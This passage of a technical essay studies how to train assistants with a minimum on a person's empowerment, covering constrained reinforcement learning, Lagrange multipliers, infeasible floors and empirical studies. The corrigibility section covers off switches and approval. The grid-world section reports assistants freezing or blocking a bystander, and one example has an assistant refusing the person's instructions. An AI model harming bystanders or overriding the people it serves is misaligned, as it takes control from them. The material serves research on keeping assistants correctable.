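Halving the margin takes four times as many episodes. The episodes must also be independent, which successive days in one person's life usually are not. The margin covers only sampling noise. If the estimator is 0.13 bits too high on average, the designer has to add another 0.13 bits to the margin, and the designer cannot detect an error in the person model by running more episodes.

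Li and colleagues tried a simple margin by training the robots with the standard model under stricter limits of 18, 15 and 10 instead of 20. The true cost fell, but the balance between reward and safety was worse than with their corrected model. They add that when the constraint comes from people's labels, the designer may have no explicit limit to tighten.

### Tests on fresh data

The designer can choose one policy and then test it on data not used to choose it, instead of widening the margin for every candidate. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) uses the term Seldonian for algorithms that keep the probability of violating a user's requirement within a limit the user sets. An earlier example, from digital marketing, learns from recorded data and guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that the new policy's expected return is at least a constant the user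 picks. A floor on average empowerment has the same form if the assistant announces its mode, because empowerment then behaves like an ordinary cost.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the idea to language models. The algorithm, HC-RLHF, works in three steps:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to choose a candidate model that looks helpful and safe.
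3. Use the second part to calculate a high-confidence upper bound on the expected harmfulness of its answers. If the bound is within the limit, return the candidate, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

For an empowerment floor, the third step would compare a lower bound on the person's average empowerment with b. The test must be strict to be useful, so good policies can fail it. With 100 episodes, a policy that gives the person a true average of 1.245 bits fails about half the time. To pass 19 times out of 20, an assistant that chooses randomly between "leave" and "decide" must give the person an average of about 1.4 bits, and it then earns 4.4 points a day.

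"Narrow" gives exactly 1 bit, so a lower bound on its empowerment is below 1 and it fails the test every time. Yet it earns 5 points and never takes the choice away. A designer who can count the slots on offer should do that instead of running a statistical test.

If a candidate fails and the designer adjusts it and tests it again on the same data, the selection problem returns. Even with fresh data each time, a policy that violates the floor has up to a 5% chance of passing each test, so after 14 attempts the chance that at least one such policy has passed can exceed 50%.

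*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) compares this approach with guarantees on expected values, which are less conservative but permit occasional violations. It also notes that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the policy it returns but cannot regulate one that someone else has already trained. A company that buys a finished assistant therefore could not use such an algorithm to regulate it.

### Planning for several possible worlds

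Sampling more episodes in a simulator does not help if the simulator is wrong. A robust CMDP instead requires the policy to meet the floor in every world from a set that the designer considers possible:

E_P(π) ≥ b for every transition model P in the set

Suppose that a clinic loses between 0% and 20% of people's requests and cancels the appointment whenever it loses one. In the worst case, "leave" gives the person 1.6 bits, compared with 2 bits with no losses. To guarantee an average of 1 bit, the calendar assistant must leave the choice to the person on 62.5% of days, which lowers its reward from 6 points a day to 5. If the clinic loses no requests, the person then has 1.25 bits on average. An assistant trained to assume no losses would leave the person an average of only 0.8 bits in the worst case.

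Lagrange multipliers can fail when a policy must be robust to uncertainty about the environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a counterexample in which the duality gap is not zero, so no multiplier recovers the best policy that meets the constraint. The earlier proof that a multiplier can replace a minimum averaged the visit frequencies of two policies to obtain a third. With several possible environments, that third policy can differ from one to another, and there may be no single policy that achieves the average in all of them.

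The paper therefore drops the multiplier and works on the policy directly. Under certain conditions, its algorithm provably converges to a nearly optimal policy that meets the limit in the worst case, within a set tolerance.

The designer still has to choose the set of worlds. If its person models included every possible habit, no policy would meet the floor on effective empowerment, because someone who always takes the nine o'clock slot has 0 bits of it whatever the assistant does.

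### How errors enter each mechanism

A linear program treats the estimated empowerment of each mode as exact. If counting gives "decide" 0.13 bits when the true value is 0, the resulting policy leaves on 46.5% of days and decides on the rest. The estimated average is then 1 bit, but the true average is 0.93 bits, and the assistant earns 6.28 points, more than it could while meeting the floor.

The Lagrange multiplier sums the gaps between the floor and the measured empowerment, so errors that average to zero largely cancel over many rounds. If the measurements are too high on average, the true empowerment averaged over training settles below the floor by the amount of that bias.

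If the price applies to the shortfall and the designer allows no shortfall, noise can only raise the price. With a noise level of 0.1 bits, "narrow" appears to fall short by 0.04 bits a day on average, although it never does. In the earlier example with a step size of 0.3, this would make the assistant switch from "narrow" to "leave" after about 5,900 rounds. The person would gain options, but the assistant would lose 3 points a day because of noise alone. With a hard budget of 1 bit, ten days of "narrow" would use up more than a third of the budget through the same apparent shortfall, leaving too little for the one "decide" day the budget was meant to allow.

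A chance constraint depends on whether each reading is above or below the floor. A "decide" day at 0 bits is easy to recognize, but half of all "narrow" days would have readings below 1 bit, and one in six days at 0.9 bits would have a reading above 1 bit. CVaR estimates can be wrong when the sample is small. If the assistant decides on a random tenth of days and narrows on the others, the worst tenth of days has 0 bits, but 35% of ten-day samples contain no "decide" day and give an estimate of 1 bit.

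Shields are the most vulnerable to readings that are too high, because later readings cannot undo an action that the shield has already allowed. The recursion for V also introduces an upward bias, because it takes the maximum over the assistant's actions and so selects whichever protective action has the highest reading. If the floor is 1 bit, ten actions each lead to 0.9 bits, and the readings have independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 bits, at least one action will appear to meet the floor 82% of the time. The minimum over what could happen next biases V downward, and which effect is larger depends on how many actions and outcomes there are.

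### When people change

A policy that passes every test can still fail later because the person has changed. An estimate learned from recordings, as in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, changes when people's habits change. If someone who used to weigh all four slots starts taking the earliest one nearly every time, the estimate can fall below a floor of 1 bit, even though the assistant still offers the same slots.

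The number of options on offer can instead overstate a person's empowerment. If the person stops opening the assistant's messages and the assistant books a default slot when nobody replies, two slots on offer still count as 1 bit, although the person no longer influences the booking. A designer who records both the options offered and the replies received can tell these cases apart.

During training, Li and colleagues' method periodically collects fresh labels for a small batch of runs and compares the share that people marked unsafe with the share that the model predicted. If the model predicted too few, the method widens the dead zone. On the goal task, the robot's final cost was 18.50 with this check and 22.70 without it, against a limit of 20. A calendar assistant could similarly ask its user now and then whether they had a real choice that week. But Li and colleagues assume that the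 labels contain no mistakes, and a person who has become used to having no say may not report it.

Monitoring is also slow when the harm is small. With one independent reading a day, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of half a bit after about 24 days and a tenth of a bit after about 600 days. Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. If the designer tests 15 separate 24-day windows in a year, each with up to a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is up to 54% for a person whose options never fell below the floor.

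## When the floor cannot be met

So far the calendar assistant could always meet the floor by giving up enough reward. In practice, a floor may be impossible to meet from the start, for instance because the person's only clinic assigns every appointment. It may become impossible to meet later and only in some states, as when a clinic that used to take requests loses its booking system. A floor that can be met may also look impossible. Suppose the floor is 1.8 bits, which the assistant can meet by leaving the choice to the person on 90% of days, and the designer adds the 0.245-bit margin for 100 episodes of data. The requirement becomes 2.045 bits, but no mode gives more than 2. An estimator that underestimates empowerment has the same effect.

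Each situation needs a different remedy. If no policy could meet the floor, the specification is wrong, and the designer should find the mistake before deployment. After an accident, the assistant needs a response it can carry out right away. If the measurement is wrong, the designer needs more data or a better estimator, and lowering the floor would take options away from the person for no reason.

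### What each mechanism does by default

Suppose the clinic starts losing three in four requests and cancels the appointment whenever it loses a request, while the rewards stay the same. "Leave" now gives the person 0.5 bits, "narrow" 0.25 and "decide" still 0. No policy meets the floor of 1 bit, so a linear program for this problem has no solution and gives the designer no policy.

By contrast, an adjustable penalty that starts at 4 points per bit with a step size of 0.3 climbs past 16 after 41 rounds. Half a bit then outweighs the 8 points a day the assistant loses by leaving every choice to the person, so it switches to "leave". The gap stays at 0.5 bits, so the penalty keeps rising by 0.15 at each update and reaches about 166 points per bit after another 1,000 rounds. A mode that earned no reward would then beat "leave" if it gave the person 0.52 bits instead of 0.5.

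The assistant has in effect become the empowerment maximizer that the floor was meant to avoid. Its behaviour also changes where the floor can be met. If a quarter of the appointments are at another clinic that still works, the best possible average is 0.875 bits, which is below the floor. The Lagrange multiplier therefore keeps rising, and the assistant offers four slots at the working clinic, although two would meet the floor there.

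Smaller steps only delay this. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026), which studies several agents under shared limits, divides the step coefficient β by the square root of the number of training episodes K. A constant shortfall of half a bit would still raise the Lagrange multiplier to 0.5 · β · √K by the end of training. The paper's analysis of violations assumes that some policy satisfies every limit with room to spare, so it does not cover a floor that cannot be met.

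The Lagrange multiplier also stays high after the accident, a problem control engineers call windup. If the clinic repairs its system after those 1,000 rounds, the multiplier takes about 540 more rounds to fall from 166 to 4 at 0.3 a round. During that time, the assistant leaves every choice to the person and earns 2 points a day instead of 6.

The Lagrange multiplier can also grow when the floor is achievable but the agent has not yet learned to meet it. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) uses this growth to train an agent that cannot yet do its task. It sets a minimum level of success as the constraint, and the multiplier grows so that training concentrates on success until the agent reaches that level. Early in training, such a run looks much like one with an impossible constraint.

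Some of the other mechanisms leave the person worse off because they no longer distinguish between the modes. All three modes now count equally against a chance constraint, so the assistant decides every day and the person gets 0 bits instead of a possible 0.5. A CVaR floor still favours "leave" because it depends on how far the worst days fall short.

A hard budget of 1 bit of shortfall every ten days runs out in two days even under "leave". Once the assistant exceeds the budget, a fixed penalty replaces the reward at every step. The penalty is again the same for every mode, so the assistant has no reason to protect the human's remaining half bit of empowerment.

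When the floor cannot be met, a worst-case shield permits no action, so the outcome depends on the default its programmers chose. The shield of Jansen and colleagues always permits the safest action, but here every action has a risk of 1, so it permits all of them, including "decide". Constrained policy optimization can also reach a point where no update is permitted. Designers then have to write a recovery rule by hand, as Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Feasible Actor-Critic*.

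### Capping the price

The simplest way to keep the Lagrange multiplier from growing without limit is to cap it. When the floor is strictly feasible, meaning some policy exceeds it, the optimal multiplier has a known bound, and a cap above that bound does no harm. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) calls strict feasibility a mild condition, because designers usually know a policy that meets the requirement with room to spare. In the calendar example that policy is "leave", but an accident at the clinic can mean that "leave" no longer exceeds the floor.

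If the cap on the Lagrange multiplier is too low, the floor is not enforced. Suppose the clinic works and the cap is 3. "Leave" and "narrow" are then worth 8 points each and "decide" is worth 10, so the assistant decides every day. The person has 0 bits of empowerment even though the floor can be met, and the multiplier stays at 3.

Even a cap that is safe in ordinary times can fail in an accident. A cap of 8, the bound a designer can work out from "leave" alone, is high enough while the clinic works. After the clinic breaks down, "leave" is worth 6 under that cap, "narrow" 7 and "decide" 10, so the assistant takes over just when the person has the fewest options. Only a cap above 16 would prevent this.

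A high cap also has drawbacks. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, keep the multiplier between zero and a maximum, and warn that a small multiplier leads to unsafe behaviour and a large one to excessive caution. Their bound on training time grows with the seventh power of the cap when the cap is large, so doubling it can make the bound 128 times larger.

Their method adds a penalty that applies only while the policy violates the constraint. The penalty is proportional to the current violation, so it does not accumulate over time. It is also divided by the squared length of the constraint's gradient, which measures how strongly a change in the policy affects the constraint. When a floor is impossible to meet, this gradient can shrink towards zero as the policy approaches the most empowerment the person can have. The penalty would then grow until it reached the limits set for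 numerical stability. Their theory assumes strict feasibility, so it does not cover this case.

### Finding the states where the floor is out of reach

A designer who has a model of the world can check directly whether a floor can be met. A floor that must always hold cannot be met from any state where V(s), the value computed by the shield's recursion, is below the floor. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability gives the same information for continuous systems.

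*Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros, 2024) gives a way to test whether limits on averages can be met in finite worlds with known probabilities. The algorithm alternates between two sets of visit frequencies, one that some policy can produce and one that satisfies the constraints, and keeps a running sum of the difference. If the constraints can be met, the difference shrinks to zero. Otherwise it settles at a fixed nonzero value and the running sum diverges. The direction of the difference then shows how to relax the constraints, and the algorithm also finds a policy that violates them least. In the calendar example, that policy is "leave" every day.

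*Feasible Actor-Critic* needs no model. It calls a state infeasible if every policy exceeds the cost limit from there. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop, so it is in an infeasible state if it is 9 metres from a wall. Averaging over starting states hides the infeasible ones, as it hid the busy people among the quiet ones in the calendar example.

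The method gives each state its own price λ(s), which a neural network learns alongside the policy. After each batch of experience, the program changes λ(s) in proportion to

(expected total cost from s) − d

where d is the limit. The price falls to zero where the policy is safely inside the limit and settles at a positive value where the policy is exactly at the limit. In an infeasible state the difference is positive whatever the policy does, so the price grows without end, and this growth marks the state as infeasible.

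Giving each state its own Lagrange multiplier would also solve the calendar assistant's windup problem. The multiplier for "clinic works" stays near 4 while the one for "clinic loses requests" climbs, so the assistant returns to a multiplier of 4 as soon as the clinic recovers. But if a network computes the multipliers, they all depend on the same weights, so a runaway multiplier in one state may distort those of similar states.

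In practice, the program needs a threshold above which it treats the Lagrange multiplier as infinite. Ma and colleagues used 2, which they estimated from the ratio of the average gradient sizes of reward and cost. Such a rule can mark a state as infeasible when the floor could be met there with a large multiplier. If the clinic lost only half of the requests, "leave" would give 1 bit and the floor could be met with a multiplier of 8. A threshold of 6 seems high enough when the usual multiplier is 4, but it would mark that state as infeasible.

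The tests used simulated robots that had to collect bonuses while taking unsafe actions no more than 10% of the time. The table gives the number of test episodes out of 100 that exceeded this limit, with the average reward in brackets. The other methods limit the average rate of unsafe actions over all starting states.

| Task | Feasible Actor-Critic | Constrained policy optimization | TRPO with one price | PPO with one price |
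|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, buttons | 3 (17.1) | 73 (25.7) | 52 (18.8) | 66 (20.5) |
| Car, goal | 8 (7.5) | 77 (18.6) | 69 (12.5) | 47 (11.0) |

The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because a robot that just meets a limit on average will exceed it in about half of its episodes. In one recorded episode, moving blocks surrounded the robot and its multiplier rose above the threshold. The robot turned around and waited. When the blocks moved away, the multiplier fell and the robot continued to its destination. The researchers acknowledge that training can still oscillate, that it is sensitive to how the multiplier network is updated, and that feasibility should be judged more accurately.

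### Four designed responses

Once the assistant has detected that the floor is out of reach, it needs a rule for what to do. The table compares four rules for the broken clinic. It assumes that a person without the assistant would hear about only two of the four slots and so have 0.25 bits of empowerment. V(π), E(π) and C(π) are the average daily reward, empowerment and shortfall under policy π, E₀ is the person's empowerment without the assistant, and x is the amount by which the designer lets the floor drop.

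| Response | Rule | Person's empowerment (bits) | Reward a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least shortfall first | minimize C(π), then maximize V(π) among the policies that tie | 0.5 | 2 |
| Paid relaxation | maximize V(π) − 10x² subject to E(π) ≥ 1 − x | 0.2 | 6.8 |
| Floor relative to no assistant | maximize V(π) subject to E(π) ≥ min(1, E₀) | 0.25 | 6 |
| Handing back control | stop acting when the floor is out of reach | 0.25 | 0 |

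Minimizing the shortfall first protects the person most. Unlike an ever-growing multiplier on average empowerment, this rule gives no credit for options above the floor, so the assistant would offer two slots at the working clinic, not four. It also has no multiplier that builds up while the floor can't be met. When the clinic recovers, the smallest possible shortfall returns to zero, and the rule again enforces the strict daily floor.

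The drawback is that even the smallest reduction in shortfall outweighs any amount of task reward. A designer can relax the rule by accepting any policy whose shortfall is within some tolerance of the minimum. With a tolerance of 0.1 bits, the assistant decides on a fifth of the days and earns 3.6 points a day instead of 2.

Paid relaxation treats the floor as negotiable. Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, let the program choose the policy and the relaxation x together and charge a cost h(x) for relaxing. At the best choice, the cost of relaxing the floor a little further equals the reward gained by doing so:

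h′(x) = λ

With h(x) = 10x², the left side is 20x. At the broken clinic, each bit of empowerment lowers the reward by 16 points, so the shortfall x is 0.8 bits and the person keeps 0.2 bits. The multiplier settles at 16 instead of growing without limit.

This rule relaxes the floor even when it is attainable. At a working clinic, each bit requires giving up 4 points, so x is 0.2 and the person gets 0.8 bits instead of 1. A designer can prevent this by penalizing relaxation by at least 4 points per bit from the start and forbidding the program to raise the floor. The guarantees that Ding and colleagues prove apply to the relaxed floor, not the original one. The theory needs only a policy that strictly exceeds some relaxed floor, which is a much weaker condition than usual.

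In a larger version of the monitoring robot's problem, the researchers deliberately made the minimum times in the two regions impossible to meet. A method without relaxation produced a robot that gave up its task and did not monitor the hub at all. With relaxation, the robot divided its time among all three areas and earned more reward. When the researchers raised the penalty for relaxing the minimums, the program relaxed them less.

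If the floor is set relative to what the person would have without the assistant, the assistant can meet it on average whenever it can reproduce that situation by doing nothing. The assistant is also no longer held responsible for the clinic's failure. But this floor does little for people who have few options of their own. Someone who would have 0 bits without help gets a floor of 0, even if the assistant could easily give them 1 bit.

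The floor also depends on how the designer defines the baseline E₀. Suppose the assistant moved all the person's appointments to a clinic that assigns fixed times. If E₀ describes the person's options from today onwards, it is now 0 bits, and the assistant has lowered the floor by harming the person. The designer could instead estimate the options the person would have if the assistant had never acted, but this becomes harder every year.

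*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes a similar comparison at each step. Here a corrigible agent is one that people can correct or switch off. The paper scores the loss of human control from 0 to 1 and forbids any action that would raise the expected loss above what doing nothing would cause, so doing nothing always passes this test. A separate penalty measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals. It counts gains as well as losses, so if those goals included the person's choice of slots, an assistant that repaired the booking system would be penalized. A penalty for an empowerment floor should count only losses.

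Handing back control gives up the whole task reward, and it helps only if the person can take over. At the broken clinic, it leaves them with 0.25 bits, half of what the assistant could have preserved. If they could phone the clinic and bypass the faulty system, it would leave them with more than the assistant could. Nayebi's agent has the less drastic option of proposing an action and waiting for approval. It gets a reward of +1 for waiting, and −1 for either acting without approval or switching itself off unasked. This works well only if the person pays attention. Nayebi's guarantee that this benefits people assumes that the person always switches the agent off when its action would be worse than stopping.

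### A worked order of priorities

These responses can conflict, so a designer needs an order of priorities. Nayebi gives the agent five separate utilities. In descending order of importance they are waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible changes, and doing the task. The agent maximizes their weighted sum with weights α₁ > α₂ > α₃ > α₄ > α₅, which must also satisfy

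α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + B · α₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + B · α₅

α₄ > (2B / |c|) · α₅

where the task reward lies between −B and B, and |c| is the smallest penalty for an irreversible action that the agent must always avoid.

Suppose B is 10, |c| is 0.5 and α₅ is 1. Then α₄ must exceed 40, and the weights 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1 satisfy every condition. An irreversible action loses at least 0.5 · 41 = 20.5 points, while the task reward can change by at most 20, so no gain on the task can offset that loss. A lie loses 84 points and could gain at most 61 from the two utilities below it.

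The paper has no empowerment floor, but a designer could add one, ranked below avoiding irreversible changes and above the task. Shortfall can be arbitrarily small, so no finite weight makes every shortfall outrank the task. If differences of 0.1 bits or more must always outrank the task, the weight on shortfall has to exceed 20 / 0.1 = 200. An irreversible action could then gain 200 points by removing a 1-bit shortfall and 20 more from the task, so α₄ must exceed 440. The rule in the table avoids such weights by solving one problem after the other.

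At the broken clinic, an assistant with this ordering would propose a booking and wait, tell the person that the clinic is losing requests, and refuse to lock them into another clinic's fixed times without approval. Among the remaining choices, it would prefer "leave". Because approval ranks above the floor, the person can also tell the assistant to decide everything until the clinic recovers. If the floor ranked higher, the assistant would have to refuse, much as the Lunar Lander copilot kept its pilot from landing. Ganai and colleagues call a constraint soft if a system may violate it only to satisfy a hard one. Here the floor would be soft relative to the person's instructions.

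Errors in the learned utilities weaken the ordering. Nayebi proves that the probability of failure in a single step is at most (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) · ε, where each margin Δ is the amount by which a safety utility outweighs everything below it, and ε combines errors in learning and planning. With the weights above, the margins are 1, 23 and 0.5. Keeping this bound below 1% requires ε to be at most about 0.003 points, on a scale where a good step earns up to 125. Making the first four weights ten times larger raises the permitted ε to 0.76, but also multiplies any error in those four utilities by ten.

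The multi-step version of the theorem is harder to apply because it requires every margin to exceed 2M · γ / (1 − γ), where M is α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + B · α₅. The margin that protects against irreversible actions is at most α₄, and the conditions on the weights make M more than 4.5 times α₄. The requirement can therefore hold only if γ is below 0.1, so a reward two steps away would count for less than 1% of its value. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps between the weights as γ approaches 1, but larger weights also raise M, so γ would still have to be below 0.1.

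## What has been tested on assistants

Searches of the research literature up to October 2026 found no experiment that trains an assistant with an explicit minimum on a person's empowerment. Heitzig and Potham, for example, make human empowerment the assistant's only objective and expect safe behaviour, such as accepting correction, to follow without separate constraints. Researchers have constrained other quantities instead, and the closest of these to a person's control is how often an assistant overrules that person.

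### Limiting how often a copilot overrules its pilot

*On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy* (Tan, Koleczek and colleagues, 2021) trained copilots for Lunar Lander and the first level of Super Mario Bros. At each step, the copilot receives the game state and the pilot's chosen action, then either passes the action on or replaces it. Each replacement counts as an override.

The simplest method subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward for every override. In another, the designer sets a target override rate, such as 10% of steps, and the program adjusts the penalty like a Lagrange multiplier. The strictest method gives the copilot a budget of overrides for each episode and includes the remaining budget in the state, as Sauté RL does with shortfall. Unlike Sauté RL, it also enforces the budget. Once the budget is used up, the program carries out the pilot's actions unchanged and reduces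 the copilot's reward if it still tries to override them. The limit therefore holds in every episode from the start of training. This is possible because the copilot can always comply by doing what the pilot asks.

All the pilots were programs. In Lunar Lander, one did nothing, one was an expert that repeated its previous action 80% of the time, one was an expert that acted at random 25% of the time, and one fired only its side engines to move towards the landing site. In Super Mario, the pilot was an expert that made random mistakes. The researchers trained ten copilots for each setting and tested each one over 100 episodes.

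The fixed penalty usually needed the fewest overrides to reach a given score. In Super Mario, it came close to the best possible score while overriding 21% of steps. However, a suitable penalty depends on the scale of the game's rewards. The override budget did worse in most cases. It failed badly with the pilot that repeated itself, because those flights lasted much longer and the same number of overrides was spread over more steps.

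The self-adjusting penalty tended to produce frequent overrides whatever the target, and Tan and colleagues conclude that it can't handle users who want very few. A user who sets the target to 10% may therefore lose control more often than that. Tan and colleagues also observe that the method encourages overrides while the rate is below the target. One possible reason is that the published update doesn't stop the penalty at zero, and a negative penalty is a reward. With an empowerment floor, the same omission would reward the assistant for taking options away from anyone whose empowerment is above the floor.

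According to Tan and colleagues, earlier work by Schaff and Walter instead minimized overrides subject to a minimum score. A designer could similarly maximize empowerment subject to a minimum task reward. With a minimum of 5 points a day, the calendar assistant would leave the choice to the person on five days in eight, for an average of 1.25 bits. But this sets no minimum on empowerment, so if the task became harder, the assistant would take options away from the person to keep the reward at 5.

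### What an override count misses

A limit on overrides protects an option only in proportion to how often the person uses it. Suppose a person at the two doors presses "left" one time in twenty, and the copilot turns every left press into a right press. It overrides 5% of presses, which is within a 10% limit, but both buttons now open the same door, so the person's empowerment is 0 bits.

The number of overrides can be zero even when the person has no control. In "decide" mode, the calendar assistant never receives a request, so it has nothing to override. A copilot that always opens the opposite door overrides every press, but the person still has one full bit of empowerment because their press determines which door opens.

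Some overrides preserve the pilot's options. Tan and colleagues found that overrides were more common when the lander was falling fast or tilting steeply. In a small grid world, a copilot with a high penalty for intervening did so only when the pilot was about to walk into water. An override that prevents a crash removes one choice, but the crash would have removed them all. A minimum on empowerment would therefore permit the override if empowerment were calculated far enough ahead.

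Counting overrides needs no model of the world and has no estimation error, so a designer who sets a budget of 50 overrides can check that the copilot stayed within it.

*Learning to defer*, a related line of work, trains a system to decide which cases to pass to a human expert. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) rewards the system for correct answers and sets a lower and an upper limit on the number of cases the expert receives, each with its own Lagrange multiplier. The lower limit is a floor on the number of decisions the expert makes, not on their effects. The system could meet it by passing on cases with obvious answers, which would keep the expert busy but give them little influence.

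### A bystander's options in a small grid

The 5 × 5 grid worlds of Yang and colleagues contain walls and movable boxes. A simulated user and a simulated bystander walk to goals, which reappear elsewhere once reached. The assistant earns reward only for helping the user, either by increasing the user's effective empowerment or by inferring the user's goal and helping them reach it.

The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of powers and compared the two objectives on them. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

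| What the assistant can do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from a distance | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

These rates are for generated layouts in which the user starts in a spot with few exits and boxes next to it, so that the assistant has something to clear away. They also don't show how often a bystander's empowerment would fall below a floor, because they count any loss. They include a bystander whose average falls from 2 bits to 1.9, but not one who has 0.1 bits with either assistant.

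In the layouts with the greatest losses, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them moved boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. An assistant that could freeze the bystander did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. An empowerment floor enforced at every step would rule out freezing, because a frozen bystander has 0 bits of influence over where they will be three steps later.

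In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner by a box, and an assistant that could have moved the box left it there. An absolute floor on the bystander's empowerment would require the assistant to free them, but a floor set relative to an assistant that does nothing would not, because the bystander would have been trapped anyway. Yang and colleagues compare against an assistant that acts randomly and sometimes moves the box by accident, so they count leaving it there as a loss.

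As a preliminary remedy, they trained an assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on 110 other layouts, where an agent must pick up a key before entering its goal. An assistant trained for the user alone had reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106 of them. Training on the sum raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106, the user's reward fell significantly and the bystander's rose.

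A floor on the bystander's empowerment would work differently. Suppose a manager's assistant can book meeting rooms by one of three rules, and one colleague also needs rooms:

| Booking rule | Manager (bits) | Colleague (bits) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve every room | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Leave some rooms free | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Let the colleague book first | 1 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

An assistant that maximizes the sum of the manager's and the colleague's empowerment lets the colleague book first, which takes 3 bits from the manager and gives the colleague far more than 1. If company policy forbids this, the assistant reserves every room and leaves the colleague no choice. An assistant that maximizes the manager's empowerment while keeping the colleague's at 1 bit or more leaves some rooms free in both cases.

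The sum gives one bit of a bystander's empowerment the same weight as one bit of the user's, and Yang and colleagues point out that nothing determines the correct weights. A minimum needs no such weight, but the designer still has to choose its level, and a building with twenty colleagues needs twenty minimums. The designer would also have to know what each colleague can do, which Yang and colleagues say may be unrealistic for the sum.

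### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* tests its method, Empower, on writing code. The training data are 4,138 programming problems, each with a solution written by a language model in place of a human. Empower cuts each solution at a random point and finds the longest continuation to which a language model assigns a probability above 2^−η. It then trains the assistant to write that continuation and stop. The probability threshold is 80% when η is 0.32 and about 6% when η is 4.

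A negative base-2 log probability is measured in bits, so η limits how much of the author's choice the assistant learns to make in one suggestion. This is the closest the experiment comes to limiting lost influence. However, the limit applies to the training examples, not to what the assistant writes later. It also applies to each suggestion separately, so 100 accepted suggestions of 4 bits each could decide 400 bits of a program. The human can reject a suggestion, but only if they notice that it contains a decision.

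In simulations, a language model stood in for the programmer on 554 competition problems. Empower raised the simulated programmer's success rate by 192% on average, compared with a baseline fine-tuned on the same data.

The researchers then ran a double-blind study with 18 people. Each participant worked on one of two Python problems for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant used Empower with η set to 4. The other was the same model without Empower training, limited to 20 tokens (word fragments) per suggestion.

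| Measure | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found it more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Average length of a suggestion (characters) | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Fourteen of the 18 participants preferred Empower, with a one-sided p-value of 0.015. A two-sided test would give about 0.03. The difference in relevance was not significant. Participants accepted a larger share of Empower's suggestions but fewer in total, roughly 17 each compared with 21.

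The study shows that people like an assistant that interrupts less and stops sooner. It doesn't show that they like it because it stops at decisions, since Empower's suggestions were also about half as long and much less frequent. None of these figures measures how much influence the participants had over the finished program. Enforcing a minimum of empowerment would require that measurement, and Empower's upper bound can't provide it.

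### Constrained training of language models

Constrained training has also been applied to language models, but with limits on quantities other than empowerment. In 2023, Josef Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which trains a model to maximize a reward for helpfulness while limiting a cost for harmfulness. This makes the trade-off between helpfulness and safety explicit.

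*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to GRPO, a popular training method for language models. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and scores each by how far its reward is above or below the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, so it doesn't need a second network to estimate how good an answer is. Each constraint bounds a rate, such as "at most 1% of answers may break this rule", and has a Lagrange multiplier.

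Girgis and colleagues standardize the reward and each cost separately before applying the multipliers, so that differences in scale don't determine how much each one affects the update. If a reward that varies by 10 points between answers were added with equal weight to a cost that varies by half a bit, and the sum then standardized, the reward would have 20 times as much effect, and this ratio would change from prompt to prompt. Girgis and colleagues concede that their method does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian. For an empowerment floor, the multiplier would no longer be in points of reward per bit.

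The method was tested on a 3-billion-parameter model that plans a car's route. The limits required 99% compliance with each of three rules. The table shows the model's compliance in evaluation.

| Rule | Before constrained training, real scenes | After, real scenes | After, synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collision at fault | 95.3% | 95.7% | 85.3% |
| Stay in the drivable area | 78.9% | 92.8% | 83.0% |
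| Drive in the right direction | 97.8% | 98.9% | 89.7% |

The car drove much better overall but missed all three targets. The synthetic scenes, which test whether it can correct its course, widened the gap. Likewise, an assistant trained with a floor of 1 bit could leave its user with less than 1 bit of empowerment.

A test on school mathematics problems comes closer to the purpose of a floor. The researchers trained models with a reward for short answers and a constraint on correctness. The constrained 7-billion-parameter model was correct 88.7% of the time, and its answers averaged 257 tokens. A competing method that combines the same signals without a constraint produced answers half as long but was correct 76.8% of the time. The constraint kept the model from giving up correctness for brevity, and a floor should similarly keep an assistant from giving up a person's options for task reward.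 Correctness is easy to check, though, because each problem has a known answer.

### What an empowerment cost for a conversation would need

No such answer key exists for influence. To measure a person's empowerment at one point in a coding session, a designer could follow these steps:

1. Write several instructions that the person could plausibly have given at that point.
2. Run the assistant many times on each instruction.
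3. Sort the resulting programs into groups that differ in ways that matter.
4. Calculate how much information the group carries about the instruction.

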